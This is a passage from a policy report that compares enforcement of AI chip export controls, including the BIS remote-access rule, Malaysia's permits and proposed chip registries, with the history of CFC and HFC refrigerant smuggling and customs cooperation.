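If this had applied in 2023, the shipments that Greg Lui allegedly sent to Malaysia and Singapore would have needed licences at the first border. A customs officer in Los Angeles could then have checked for a licence instead of having to guess what would happen to the shipments in Malaysia.

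American companies have a large exemption. An exporter needs no licence for these five countries if the recipient and final user have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent company, in the United States, but it must send BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its own data centre in Johor without waiting for approval.

The exemption makes commercial sense, but several people accused of smuggling chips ran American companies, including Hao Global in Texas and Earthmade in California. A smuggler could try to set up an American parent for a Malaysian subsidiary and claim the exemption. The monthly reports should help BIS notice this if someone reads them and checks unfamiliar names.

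The other main part of the rule concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* describes the aim as stopping companies from using overseas data centres to get round existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, in any country, gives companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

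An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. If all of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported processors had been H100s, their combined score would have been about 180 times the threshold. But on the power figures used earlier, 760 chips would draw only 1 to 2 megawatts, so satellites would be little help in finding data centres near the limit, and BIS will depend on what operators and their suppliers report.

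The rule anticipates several ways round the threshold:

- Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't help if the sites work as a single pool. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule counts such "linked data centers" together.
- Renting through a company from another country doesn't help if that company trains or supplies AI models for a Chinese one.
- A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this can apply to chips that are already installed.

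Operators that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A&O Shearman notes that the rule doesn't define "significant volume". The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, for instance on a shopping site, if the exporter reports it to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify.

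A Chinese company could apparently get around the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. None of the ten would cross the threshold, and data centres that share neither workloads nor equipment don't count as linked under the rule. The company could not easily combine the chips to train one large model, but it could use them to serve customers.

### What exporters have to find out

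Sellers must now obtain information about the data centre's customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. Holland & Knight write that if the data centre won't answer, BIS will presume the seller knew of the forbidden use. A&O Shearman and National Law Review instead describe a refusal as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before going ahead. A cautious company would stop the sale under either reading.

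BIS can't make Malaysia confirm a buyer, so it makes the seller question the buyer instead. This partly substitutes for the importing government's role in iPIC, but the person answering the questions may be the smuggler. An Indonesian ozone office gained nothing from approving a forged licence, whereas a front company has a strong incentive to produce a convincing list of customers.

BIS's authority over rented computing is also open to doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it believed it needed new legislation. A data centre challenging the rule in court could cite both the advice and BIS's support for the bill.

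Holland & Knight report that, in the rule's introduction, BIS now claims its older controls always covered some rentals, such as those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many operators had read the older controls more narrowly, and BIS's own advice gave them some reason to do so.

BIS may have been reluctant to issue the rule. Its announcement credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing it, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS will still have to enforce the rule, though the details may change because the comment period is open until 19 January 2027.

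The rule also requires chip manufacturers and packaging firms to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips if BIS hasn't approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight expect immediate trouble for designers based in Israel, who can't obtain the "authorized" status. The ozone treaty lacked this kind of control at the source when Chinese factories could sell to almost any trader. The requirement should make it harder for a Chinese designer to order chips through a foreign front company, but it doesn't address resellers diverting finished Nvidia servers.

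Smugglers can also route shipments through different countries. The shipments that C4ADS traced to China went through Malaysia, Vietnam and India. Exports to Malaysia and Vietnam now require a licence, but India is on neither list. If smugglers shift to India, BIS will have to add it or rely on sellers' knowledge, as it did with Malaysia before November.

### Malaysia's permits

On 14 July 2025, before the United States required licences for AI chip exports to Malaysia, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit, with immediate effect. The ministry relied on a general clause in the country's Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which covers goods that are not on the official control list if the trader knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse them. Traders must notify the authorities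 at least 30 days before shipment.

This gives Malaysian officers a local law to enforce, as Article 4B did for customs officers in the CFC trade. The permit requirement also covers transit, which the ozone treaty did not require. But the system still depends on smugglers declaring their goods honestly. Someone who describes Nvidia servers as ordinary computers won't apply for a permit, just as Taifun didn't apply for one to export CFCs.

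Together with the November rule, the permits would let inspectors work out how many chips should still be in Malaysia and compare that number with what they find. BIS licences and monthly reports should show how many chips entered the country, and Malaysian permits should show how many left lawfully. The difference, less any chips that owners have scrapped, is the number that should remain. The two governments would need to exchange these records and use the same descriptions of the goods, which many ozone offices and customs services failed to do even within one country.

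Permits for chip shipments don't cover rented computing. A server that Alibaba rents in Johor needs no Malaysian export permit because it stays in the country, although its operator may now need an American licence.

### A register of chips

A licence describes a shipment, which can change hands several times after it arrives. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry that would track the chips themselves.

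Such a registry might work like a land register. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer. At every resale, the seller would record the new owner, but the chip would stay in the seller's name until the new owner confirmed the purchase. A reseller that sent 100 servers to China could leave them in its own name, but it would then fail the first inspection. If it registered a false buyer instead, that buyer would have to confirm the purchase and produce the servers for inspectors.

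Governments could not track CFC-12 this way, so they could match licences only up to the point of import. Chip records can continue for as long as the hardware is useful, and keeping them requires less help from the importing country. BIS could run the registry and make registration a condition of buying.

The registry's quality would depend on resellers' reports. An honest small firm might forget to record a sale, and a smuggler might falsely report that 50 chips had burned out. The registry would need rules for proving that a chip is scrap, perhaps by returning it. It would also start with many chips missing, since Nvidia and its rivals have already sold millions, some of which have changed hands several times. Owners of older chips could register them voluntarily, but those with smuggled chips would not.

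Attestation and location verification can check registered chips but can't detect chips that were never registered. To find those, BIS would have to compare manufacturers' production records with initial registrations, much as ozone officials compared production with reported sales.

Commercial secrecy is likely to be the main objection to a complete registry. It would reveal how much computing power each company owns, which its competitors would like to know. Brack and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem with chemical companies and proposed sharing the companies' trade data only if commercially sensitive information was protected. Chip buyers might accept a registry that showed inspectors only the serial numbers for the site they were visiting.

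### Which governments would answer

The ozone experience suggests an obvious addition, which is for BIS to ask the receiving country about a buyer before it grants a licence. The known chip cases give an idea of how much this would achieve. All of the entries are inferences from what prosecutors and reporters have described:

| Case | What the receiving country might have told BIS |
|---|---|
| Orders in the name of Thai companies | Whether the companies knew about the orders |
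| Earthmade | That recipients in Malaysia were freight companies, with no data centre |
| Super Micro servers | Whether the buyer had anywhere to run $2.5 billion of equipment |
| Taiwan | That the site lacked the power for 130 servers, although inspectors had already seen this and the sale went ahead |
| Megaspeed | Probably nothing alarming, since the company was real and had working data centres |
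| Gatekeeper | Nothing, because the papers described ordinary computer parts |

The question would have been useful in about half of these cases. It works best when a front company has no real business, and worst when a genuine cloud company diverts some of its stock. Similarly, iPIC could expose a false importer but not a real one whose gas went on to India.

It also depends on the receiving government wanting to know about smuggling. Singapore has opened investigations, Malaysia has introduced permits and seized servers, and Taiwan has indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager. All three have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington and keep their access to American chips.

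However, their interests are mixed. Chinese technology companies lease most of the data centre capacity in Johor, so strict checks on customers could reduce investment in Malaysia. Although one of Lui's associates allegedly told a Malaysian official where 27 servers had gone, the United States brought the case that followed.

If BIS asked Beijing to confirm that a Shenzhen company had no right to a server, Beijing would reply that the company was entitled to it under Chinese law. Beijing has been pushing Chinese companies towards domestic chips and might restrict Nvidia imports for that reason, but it could drop such a policy whenever those companies ran short of chips.

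In 2010 China told Russia that it had issued no export licence for the 39 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs at St Petersburg. China was a member of the Montreal Protocol, and the shipment broke its own rules. With AI chips, no second government will report a server missing once it has reached China. Matching licences is therefore most likely to work between the United States and the transit countries, where it could catch diversion before the final leg of the journey.

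### A wider agreement among suppliers

A group of supplying and transit countries could do part of what China won't. It would need the United States, where the main designers are; Taiwan, which makes most of the processors; and South Korea, where two of the three big memory makers are based. Adding Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand would cover the routes in most of the known smuggling cases. Each member would make it an offence under its own law to send listed chips to China without permission, and would confirm buyers for the other members.

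The strongest argument for an international agreement is that American agents can't arrest a reseller in Asia, whereas Taiwan's prosecutors could reach suspects and charge them under local law. An agreement would give other countries the same legal powers and make it harder for smugglers to move to a neighboring country.

Countries joined the ozone treaty partly because Article 4 would have cut them off from supplies if they stayed outside. Chip suppliers could likewise encourage countries to license re-exports and answer queries by offering easier access to those that do. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a version of this bargain. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), most countries would have received a default allocation of 790 million units of processing performance, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A government that made satisfactory security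 commitments to the United States could have received up to twice as much.

The November rule, which replaced the earlier rule, requires licences for exports to five countries because of their diversion risk, but it does not similarly reward governments that reduce that risk. The United Arab Emirates has better terms, with an exception for preapproved companies, but under a separate arrangement with Washington.

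The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is a precedent for a supplier group. The United States and its allies used it to restrict sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Members had no treaty but agreed on lists of goods, which each enforced through its own laws. The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue from CoCom's history that such coalitions weaken as their control lists grow.

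Most members will give up sales of a few plainly military products. But each addition to the list hurts another industry, often in a country that considers the goods less dangerous than the United States does. That country's government then has a reason to demand exceptions or enforce the rules half-heartedly, and companies in other countries start to wonder why they should lose business.

In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies, including those using American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration withdrew the measures before the end of the year.

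A short list still needs enforcement, however. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. No one in CoCom disputed that such machines belonged on the list, but the company had described them to Japanese officials as a simpler model. CFC smugglers also misdescribed their goods to get them past officials.

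The chip rules began with a fairly narrow set of products, which should help enforcement. But they have since expanded from shipments to rented computing, and from China to countries that Chinese companies might use. A Malaysian government willing to block server shipments to China might refuse to turn away Chinese customers who rent servers in Johor, because those customers pay for local power, land and staff. Asking Malaysia to do both at once could lose its cooperation on shipments.

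Lind and Mastanduno's argument therefore supports a small common list of only the most powerful chips and servers, with remote access left to American rules or separate deals. This system would be looser, since Chinese companies could keep renting computing power wherever the American rule didn't apply or couldn't be enforced. It would still cover the physical diversion in the court cases, which partner governments already treat as a crime.

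Washington would also have to limit its own exceptions. An American seller can now apply to send H200s to China on easier terms than a Singaporean company re-exporting the same chip. Partners might accept this as the privilege of the country that designed the chip, or they might conclude that Washington wants them to give up a market it is reopening for its own exporters.

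## Transit controls and customs cooperation

Customs officers normally ask for an import licence when goods enter a country. Cargo that only stops at a port on its way to another country doesn't legally enter, so officers may have no duty to record it and no power to open it. CFC smugglers used such stops from the Florida cases onwards, and most of the known chip schemes also ran through a third country.

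### Cargo that never officially arrives

Customs rules distinguish trans-shipment from re-export. A trans-shipped container moves from one ship to another, perhaps after waiting in a port warehouse. A re-exported container goes through import formalities before it leaves. In 1992 the members of the Montreal Protocol decided that an intermediate country must report re-exports but not trans-shipments. Brack and colleagues thought officials often confused the two, so some re-exports probably went unreported as well.

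Even correct reporting could hide a large trade. Singapore reported that it consumed only 6.6 tonnes of CFCs in 2004, weighted by their damage to ozone. Its customs data for that year show imports of 2,008 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports of 2,043 tonnes, excluding trade with Indonesia. These amounts almost cancelled out in the consumption figure.

Customs officers at busy ports also have practical reasons not to search most cargo. In 2006, officials in Rotterdam said that the port handled nine to ten million containers a year and that officers searched 1% or 2% of them. Dutch customs left goods in transit alone unless they had a definite suspicion, and traders could move such goods between containers or on to another port. Environment inspectors had wider powers to open cargo and take samples, but they could not stop illegal goods in transit either if the description and packaging were correct.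 Smugglers moving goods through the port were therefore safer if they labelled them accurately, and the same may be true of people moving Nvidia servers through a port.

Free-trade zones, where governments reduce taxes and customs formalities to attract business, created a similar gap. The Protocol doesn't exempt them, but some governments treated them as if it did. Malaysian officials considered their zones outside the country, so the CFC import ban did not apply there, although officers could step in if they had information about a crime. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that most of the CFCs smuggled into India through Nepal had first passed through Dubai's free zone. This stop helped traders hide where the gas had come from.

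Belize was stricter. It required traders in its free zones to get a permit for every transit shipment of ozone-depleting substances and to report their trade to the ozone office, and it authorized customs officers to inspect the goods. Belize has few officials and sits on a busy route between Mexico and Guatemala, so a small country could evidently control transit if it wanted to.

### The 2003 inquiry in Singapore

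In mid-2003, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency went to Singapore and asked brokers for CFCs to send to South Africa, which had banned imports. Singapore had banned the use of CFCs at home but was a hub for traders in Asia, Africa, Europe and South America. The investigators found that the authorities exercised very little control over CFCs in transit, which traders kept in private warehouses.

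The owner of one company, Leempeng Enterprises, offered a container of CFC-12 with a layer of legal HCFC-22 by the door, wrapped in plastic to discourage customs officers from searching further. He also described a trade in the other direction, in which smugglers brought new CFCs into South Africa from neighbouring countries, put them briefly into mine cooling equipment, and sold them to the United States as recycled gas. His account was specific enough for US authorities to act on, but the investigators did not buy the container, so the inquiry doesn't show how often he delivered such goods.

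Singapore had tightened its export controls by 2006. Before clearing a shipment, its environment agency emailed the ozone office of the receiving country, as under iPIC. Trading companies complained about delays, and some left the business. Officials said the emails had stopped several illegal exports. Since nobody in Singapore was using CFCs, a trader's exports should also match its imports by the end of the year, which gave officials a simple way to check each company's accounts.

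The new email checks didn't cover CFCs in transit or in free-trade zones, which Singapore still did not monitor. Officials could act on tips about hazardous waste in transit because the Basel Convention controls it. They doubted they could do the same for CFCs, because the Montreal Protocol had no such rule. A trader could therefore avoid the checks by never formally importing the CFCs.

The European Union went further, eventually requiring licences for ozone-depleting substances in transit, free zones and customs warehouses, according to *Enforcement Strategies for Combating the Illegal Trade in HCFCs and Methyl Bromide* (Grabiel and Comerford, 2013), a guide for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The EU exempted goods that left within 45 days, which is long enough for most transfers between ships. Transit fraud continued with newer refrigerants. In 2022, Spanish and EU investigators broke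 up a network that had declared a cargo as passing through Valencia to Jordan and then sold it in Spain.

### Project Sky-Hole Patching

Chinese customs proposed a different solution in April 2006. Under Project Sky-Hole Patching, customs services in Asia and the Pacific would warn each other about suspicious cargo and follow it from port to port:

1. Each service named a contact and listed importers, exporters and shipping agents that it suspected of smuggling.
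2. When a listed company sent a shipment, the exporting country notified customs in the next country and a regional intelligence office.
3. The receiving country confirmed that the cargo had arrived and kept track of it.
4. If the cargo was due to leave again, the receiving country notified the next one.
5. Any country that found a false declaration seized the goods.

The project could work without transit licences because officers needed only a reason for suspicion, which its warnings provided. It began with ozone-depleting substances in September 2006 and added hazardous waste in March 2007.

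*Project Sky-Hole-Patching* (2012), a set of slides for a customs meeting in St Petersburg, lists 21 participants, including China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Singapore, Malaysia and Nepal are not on the list. Without Singapore, warnings passed from one participant to the next would have stopped at one of the region's main transit ports.

The slides give a total of 46 seizure reports for ozone-depleting substances by the end of February 2012, covering about 796 tonnes. The average was 17 tonnes per report, or roughly one container. Warning the next port was the project's new idea, but over the same five and a half years participants sent only seven warnings about suspicious exports of these substances, little more than one a year. Most of the seizures must have started in some other way, such as an ordinary inspection or a tip.

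The World Customs Organization's *Joint WCO/UNEP operation nets large haul of ozone depleting substances* (2010) gives a similar weight for the first three years, over 700 tonnes, but counts 301 incidents. The higher count may include seizures of waste, which were much more common. Neither source compares the total with what the same countries had seized before the project. Thailand alone had seized 88 tonnes in 2005, according to UNEP's launch announcement, reposted in Pick-upau's *Project Sky Hole Parching Goes into Operation* (2006). That is more than a third of the roughly 230 tonnes that all 21 participants seized in an average year of the project, so the increase in seizures may have been modest.

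A second operation ran for six months in 2010, with customs services from about 80 countries and 275 ports and border posts. Participants sent warnings before cargo arrived far more often than in the first project, but their 52 warnings received only nine replies. The slides report 28 seizures totalling 64 tonnes, while the World Customs Organization reports 108 tonnes. The 44-tonne difference equals the amount French customs stopped in two illegal exports of HCFCs, so the slides probably left those out.

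By comparison, Grabiel and Comerford report that iPIC queries blocked at least 980 tonnes in 2012. Many of the blocked shipments were honest mistakes, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, queries before departure evidently kept more gas off the market than searches on arrival, and they cost much less.

### Training officers and naming the goods

Operation Cool Breeze began because a customs inspector in Miami asked her mechanic why new refrigerant for her car was so expensive. She learned about the import limits and remembered seeing hundreds of CFC cylinders at the port. When she checked, many of the shipments had no permit. The law had been in force for some time, but the officers who saw the cylinders every day had not known what to look for.

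Training programmes were meant to correct this. UNEP announced the Green Customs Initiative in 2003 to teach officers about several environmental treaties at once, since few ports could spare staff for a separate course on each. It held eight regional workshops around the 2010 operation. The Multilateral Fund's 2005 evaluation of nine developing countries found the customs training valuable but recommended involving senior customs managers more. It did not test whether trained officers caught more contraband. An official in St Lucia said customs staff changed jobs so often that the training had to start again.

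Some evidence suggests that training helped. In May 2010, officers in Mombasa found two tonnes of CFCs from China while testing a random sample of imported refrigerants. Kenyan officials credited officers' awareness and good relations between agencies. This is only one case, and the explanation comes from the people responsible for the success.

Testing equipment also has limits. In Fiji, a court would not rely on an uncertified portable refrigerant identifier. Prosecutors spent $14,000 on laboratory tests abroad and an expert witness, and won fines of $1,200.

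Customs codes were a cheaper way to direct officers' attention. Almost every country uses the same international codes for traded goods, but these once grouped many refrigerants together, and traders often chose the wrong one. Brack and colleagues found shipments of HCFC-22 listed under the code for CFC-12 in one large importer's records. In January 2012 the five most common HCFCs received their own codes. The European Union also linked the codes to its licence rules, so officers who entered the code for a controlled gas saw a reminder to check for a licence. Customs inquiries about licences rose significantly, according to Grabiel and Comerford, but the reminder did not help when a smuggler declared a different gas.

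### More smuggling or more searching

Seizures depend on enforcement as well as on crime:

seizures = illegal shipments × share inspected × chance that an inspection finds them

Suppose officers open 200 refrigerant shipments at random one year and find four illegal ones, then open 400 the next year and find eight. Seizures have doubled, but 2% of the opened shipments were illegal in both years. Customs services rarely publish how many shipments they open, so outsiders usually can't calculate this rate.

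The results of Operation Demeter, the joint customs operation that now covers refrigerants and waste, illustrate the problem:

- In 2021, officers seized 101 kg of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol and 493 other items, according to the World Customs Organization's *Operation DEMETER VII clamps down on illegal transboundary shipments of waste*.
- In 2022, five countries seized 25 tonnes, according to UNEP's *International customs operation Demeter VIII produces significant HFC and HCFC seizures*.
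- In 2023 the quantity rose by more than 420%, according to the World Customs Organization's *World Ozone Day 2024* (2024). If the comparison is with those 25 tonnes, the new total was about 130.
- In 2024, 17 customs services made 99 seizures, according to UNEP (2025).
- The next operation caught 168 tonnes, according to the World Customs Organization's *Rise of illicit trade in plastic and e-waste reported*.

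Smuggling can't have grown 250-fold between 2021 and 2022. Each operation lasts only a few weeks, so two or three containers or the choice of ports can change the total completely.

Part of the increase in seizures in 2024 came from more services reporting them. UNEP says that the number of services reporting seizures rose by 70% and the number of seizures by 115%, which implies about 10 services and 46 seizures in 2023. At the 2023 rate per service, 17 services would have made about 78 seizures, so the extra services account for about 32 of the 53 additional seizures. The other 21 could reflect more smuggling, better targeting or simply more inspections.

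The most recent figures come from a June 2026 Environmental Investigation Agency bulletin, summarised in Refindustry's *EIA reports refrigerant smuggling cases ahead of Montreal Protocol meeting* (2026). Governments had reported more than 320 refrigerant smuggling cases in 18 countries since April 2025, involving over 751 tonnes. That is about 270 cases a year, ten times the average rate between 2002 and early 2023.

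Much of this increase may come from changes in what governments control and report. The examples in the bulletin mainly involve HFCs, newer refrigerants that don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The Protocol has limited HFCs only since 2019, so most of these shipments would not have counted as illegal trade in the CFC years. Reporting is also still voluntary, so a few governments that report thoroughly can raise the total. The record shows that refrigerant smuggling continues, but it isn't good evidence that smuggling has grown tenfold.

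### Who can stop a server in transit

Transit governments don't appear to publish regular counts of the AI servers their officers open, so the main evidence about their powers comes from individual cases.

Malaysia has the clearest rule because its 2025 permit requirement covers transit. Its customs officers have already seized servers. The free-trade zones could be a weak point if officials still regard them as outside the country, as they did for CFCs. Taiwan can stop exports under its own law, as it did with some of the servers in the Taiwanese case.

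Singapore has relied on fraud law instead. In 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS. Prosecutors in such a case can focus on what the defendants told the supplier and don't have to prove that the onward shipment broke an export rule. Fraud law is useful after a sale, but it gives customs officers less reason to stop a shipment at the port, particularly if a Singaporean company bought the servers and had them delivered elsewhere.

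Thailand is harder to assess. Thai customs seized about 1,200 cylinders during the 2010 refrigerant operation, so its officers can find goods that Thai law bans. But American prosecutors brought both of the large chip cases with reported Thai buyers, and there is no public evidence that Thai officers inspected the servers.

Hong Kong took part in Sky-Hole Patching and seized 100 cylinders of CFC-12 in September 2010. But American chip rules treat it as part of China, and the Hong Kong government doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral trade restrictions, so a server that reaches Hong Kong has, for practical purposes, reached China.

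International customs codes put AI servers in the same group as ordinary computers, so the codes are little help to officers in these places. American officials have better information, because exporters must electronically file the details of a shipment before it leaves, including an export control number if the goods are controlled. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS and US customs can read these filings, which are otherwise confidential.

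Governments can add digits to the international customs codes. Malaysia could create a separate code for servers with controlled chips and link it to the permit requirement, as the European Union did for refrigerants. An honest freight company would then learn that it needed a permit. The alleged Gatekeeper smugglers, who declared Nvidia chips as ordinary computer parts, would have ignored the new code as they did the old one. But false declarations would be easier to prove, because a trader could no longer claim that "computer" was an accurate description.

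### American checks abroad

BIS can also inspect buyers abroad itself. Its officers, some of whom work from American embassies and consulates, can visit a buyer before BIS grants a licence to check that the business is real, and can carry out end-use checks after delivery. They have no police powers abroad, so they depend on the buyer's cooperation and often on the host government's, as when Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities.

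A visit works better if officers check the shipment's records first. Avellar and Grunewald recommend comparing the licence with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's record of what arrived. If a licence names a data centre in Johor but the waybill ends at a freight company, officers have a reason to visit before the servers leave again. BIS already has the authority to make these comparisons, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so. Smugglers can defeat this method by forging papers, so it works best against careless ones.

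BIS's budget limits how often it can do any of this. CNAS put that budget at $191 million in 2025, when the White House requested $313 million for the following year. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, but it is unclear whether Congress has granted it. Avellar and Grunewald expect that even $450 million would not fully close the gap, partly because BIS's technology is out of date.

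The funding request is large for BIS but small compared with the trade it polices. It equals the price of about 830 servers at the rate in the Taiwanese case, and the buyer in the Super Micro case alone placed orders worth more than five times the request. BIS must also use the money to police every other kind of export it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The November 2026 rule has also given it more licence applications to check.

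Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS share inspections with private auditors it accredits, though no accreditation system exists yet. This could allow many more inspections, but auditors who depend on exporters for business may be reluctant to report them. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors itself and repeating a random sample of their inspections.

### Port-to-port warnings for servers

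Following every shipment of AI servers would be manageable for such a valuable trade. Megaspeed's 136,000 processors would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. If these travelled in batches of 20, customs would have had to follow about 850 shipments over roughly three years, or 290 a year, each worth over $5 million. Britain's office for the rough-diamond trade, where cargoes are also small and valuable, issued almost 250 licences a month in 2006 with three staff, although checking that servers have arrived takes longer than issuing a licence.

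Warnings to customs in the receiving country could cover all large shipments, not only those from suspected companies, which would catch buyers with no criminal record. CNAS has proposed that companies notify BIS whenever they export or re-export controlled chips or transfer their ownership. BIS could pass the relevant notices to customs in the receiving country, with the serial numbers and the address of the data centre. Officers there would confirm that the servers had arrived and report any plan to re-export them.

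The main weakness of the 2010 operation was the lack of responses, as 52 warnings produced only nine replies. BIS could refuse a buyer further licences until someone confirmed that the last shipment had arrived, a remedy that ozone officials lacked. The buyer would then have a reason to press its own customs service for an answer. Inspectors would still have to test the machines later.

Chip export controls can't copy the last step of Sky-Hole Patching, in which Chinese customs could take over when a suspicious cargo reached China. In June 2010, it seized 15 tonnes of CFC-12 this way. China had proposed the project, and its customs service later helped pay for the Demeter operations, as UNEP (2023) reports. But Chinese customs has no duty to look for smuggled servers, so Malaysia or Thailand would have to stop them before they left.

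This also makes the World Customs Organization's network a poor channel for chip warnings, since Chinese customs helps run its operations and could see which companies were under suspicion. A smaller group would be safer, but smugglers could move their routes to countries outside it. When Poland and Bulgaria stepped up checks on smuggled HFCs, Romania became an important route into the European Union. India and Vietnam would be sensible early members of a group for chips, since C4ADS has already traced shipments through both and their customs services took part in Sky-Hole Patching.

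## What changes in supply and demand did to smuggling

HFC smugglers could shift their routes to Romania because European buyers still wanted cheap gas and Chinese factories still made it. CFC smuggling into rich countries eventually declined during years when governments were prosecuting smugglers, closing factories and banning the use of CFCs, and owners were scrapping the machines that needed them. Comparing the dates of these changes with estimates of illegal trade gives some idea of which ones mattered. The legal supply of AI chips to China has also changed several times since 2025, so a similar comparison is possible for chip smuggling.

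### How CFC smuggling declined

| Date | Change | Illegal trade around that time |
|---|---|---|
| From 1990 | Rising US tax on CFCs | 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes into the United States in 1994–95 |
| 1995–2003 | US task force and prosecutions | Said to be falling by the late 1990s, no figure |
| 2000 | Russian factories close | China had already become the main source |
| October 2000 | EU bans most sale and use | 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, no later figure |
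| By 2007 | Chinese factories close | Traders still offering CFC-12 in 2005 |
| Throughout | Owners retire old machines | No separate estimate |

The United States began taxing CFCs in 1990. By 1995 the rate was $5.35 per pound, or about $11.80 per kg, roughly six times the price of CFC-12 in China. Suppose a lawful importer bought the gas for $2 per kg, paid the tax and sold at cost, for $13.80. A smuggler who also bought at $2 and sold at $13.80 would have broken even with 86% of shipments seized.

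The tax helps to explain why smuggling began before the production ban of January 1996. The official smuggling estimate covers 1994 and 1995, when American factories could still make limited amounts of CFCs, but the tax and the shrinking production limits had already made legal CFCs expensive. The tax also reduced demand by giving garages a reason to recycle old gas or convert cars to a substitute. It therefore both encouraged and discouraged smuggling, and there isn't enough data to say which effect was larger.

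The tax gave the US government a financial reason to pursue smugglers. At the rates for those two years, the tax on 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes would have been about $70 million to $180 million.

The Environmental Investigation Agency says American prosecutions had created an effective deterrent by the late 1990s. But the count of 119 convictions begins in 1998, which means many of them came after smuggling had supposedly started to fall. Earlier cases such as Operation Cool Breeze may have deterred some traders, but demand was probably falling at the same time.

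American car makers had switched new models to HFC-134a by about 1995. If the cars then on the road were spread evenly over 15 model years, and owners scrapped each one at 15, a third of those using CFC-12 would have been off the road by 2000 without any enforcement. Demand also depended on how much more CFC-12 the remaining cars needed as they aged. Companies that had stored CFC-12 before the ban met some of this demand legally, which left less for smugglers to supply.

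Europe is a rough comparison. Its machines were ageing too, but its authorities didn't break up a major smuggling ring until 1997, and Chinese traders were still offering to supply European buyers a year later. If smuggling into the United States was already falling by then, prosecutions probably explain part of the difference. This is weak evidence because the two markets differed in other ways. For example, far more American cars had air conditioning. Also, nobody seems to have published yearly estimates of smuggling into either market.

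The EU's ban on the sale and use of CFCs took effect in October 2000, with a few exceptions. Taifun and others could no longer excuse their sales by claiming the gas was recycled, because most customers were now barred from buying even recycled CFCs. An inspector who found CFC-12 on sale no longer had to prove where it came from. The ban also reduced demand by forcing owners to convert or replace their machines.

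### Closing the factories

In the late 1990s the World Bank and donor countries agreed to pay Russian CFC producers to close, and Russian production ended in 2000. By then Chinese CFCs had replaced Russian ones in most known smuggling cases. Closing the Russian plants therefore probably didn't reduce smuggling much at the time, but it meant that traders couldn't go back to Russia when China's factories later closed.

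In 1999, the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay $150 million for China to close its CFC production. A later agreement brought the deadline forward from 2010 to 2007. In 2005, partway through the closures, the Environmental Investigation Agency found traders still illegally offering CFC-12. The "recycled" CFCs that went from China to Russia in 2007 and 2008 could have come from old stock, hidden production or real recycling.

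A rough estimate is consistent with CFC smuggling having fallen by about half before 2007. Brack and colleagues valued illegal CFC trade at $25 million to $60 million a year in 2006. At the earlier price of $40 per 13.6 kg cylinder, this equals about 8,500 to 20,000 tonnes, compared with estimates of 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes for the 1990s. A different price would change the result, and the 1990s estimates were themselves poor.

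The closures also made illegal shipments easier to recognize, a benefit that doesn't depend on these figures. While China made CFCs lawfully, a container of new CFC-12 leaving a Chinese port could be legal. After 2007 almost any such cargo was suspect, as the 2010 St Petersburg seizure showed. But closing the known factories didn't stop people from opening others, as the later CFC-11 emissions revealed.

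### Smuggling moved to the replacements

HCFC smuggling is a better test of how much policing alone could achieve. By the time governments restricted HCFCs, customs services and prosecutors had more than ten years of experience with refrigerant smuggling. If their work had been the main reason CFC smuggling declined, they should have been able to stop a similar trade in HCFCs from growing.

Smuggling continued with HCFCs. In 2007 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase these chemicals out faster. The following year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, UNEP estimated that up to ten ships a day were carrying small illegal consignments into southern Europe. In the United States, Kroy's 418 tonnes of HCFC-22 were worth almost $4 million. Another company, Mar-Cone Appliance Parts, bought and sold 101 tonnes worth about $850,000. A court ordered it to pay more than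 $1 million, a penalty that, unlike Taifun's, exceeded the value of the goods. The smugglers used methods familiar from the CFC cases.

Smuggling then moved to HFCs, whose supply the EU began limiting in 2015. Companies had stockpiled heavily in 2014, which delayed the shortage. But when the limit tightened in 2018 to 37% below its starting level, prices peaked at six to 13 times those of 2015. A smuggler who could still buy abroad at the 2015 price would have broken even if 83% to 92% of shipments were seized.

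Illegal trade grew quickly. The Environmental Investigation Agency surveyed 18 people in the industry across 11 EU countries, and more than 80% knew of or suspected illegal trade. The survey was too small to measure the size of this trade, but European authorities also seized more than 918 tonnes of HFCs between 2018 and 2020.

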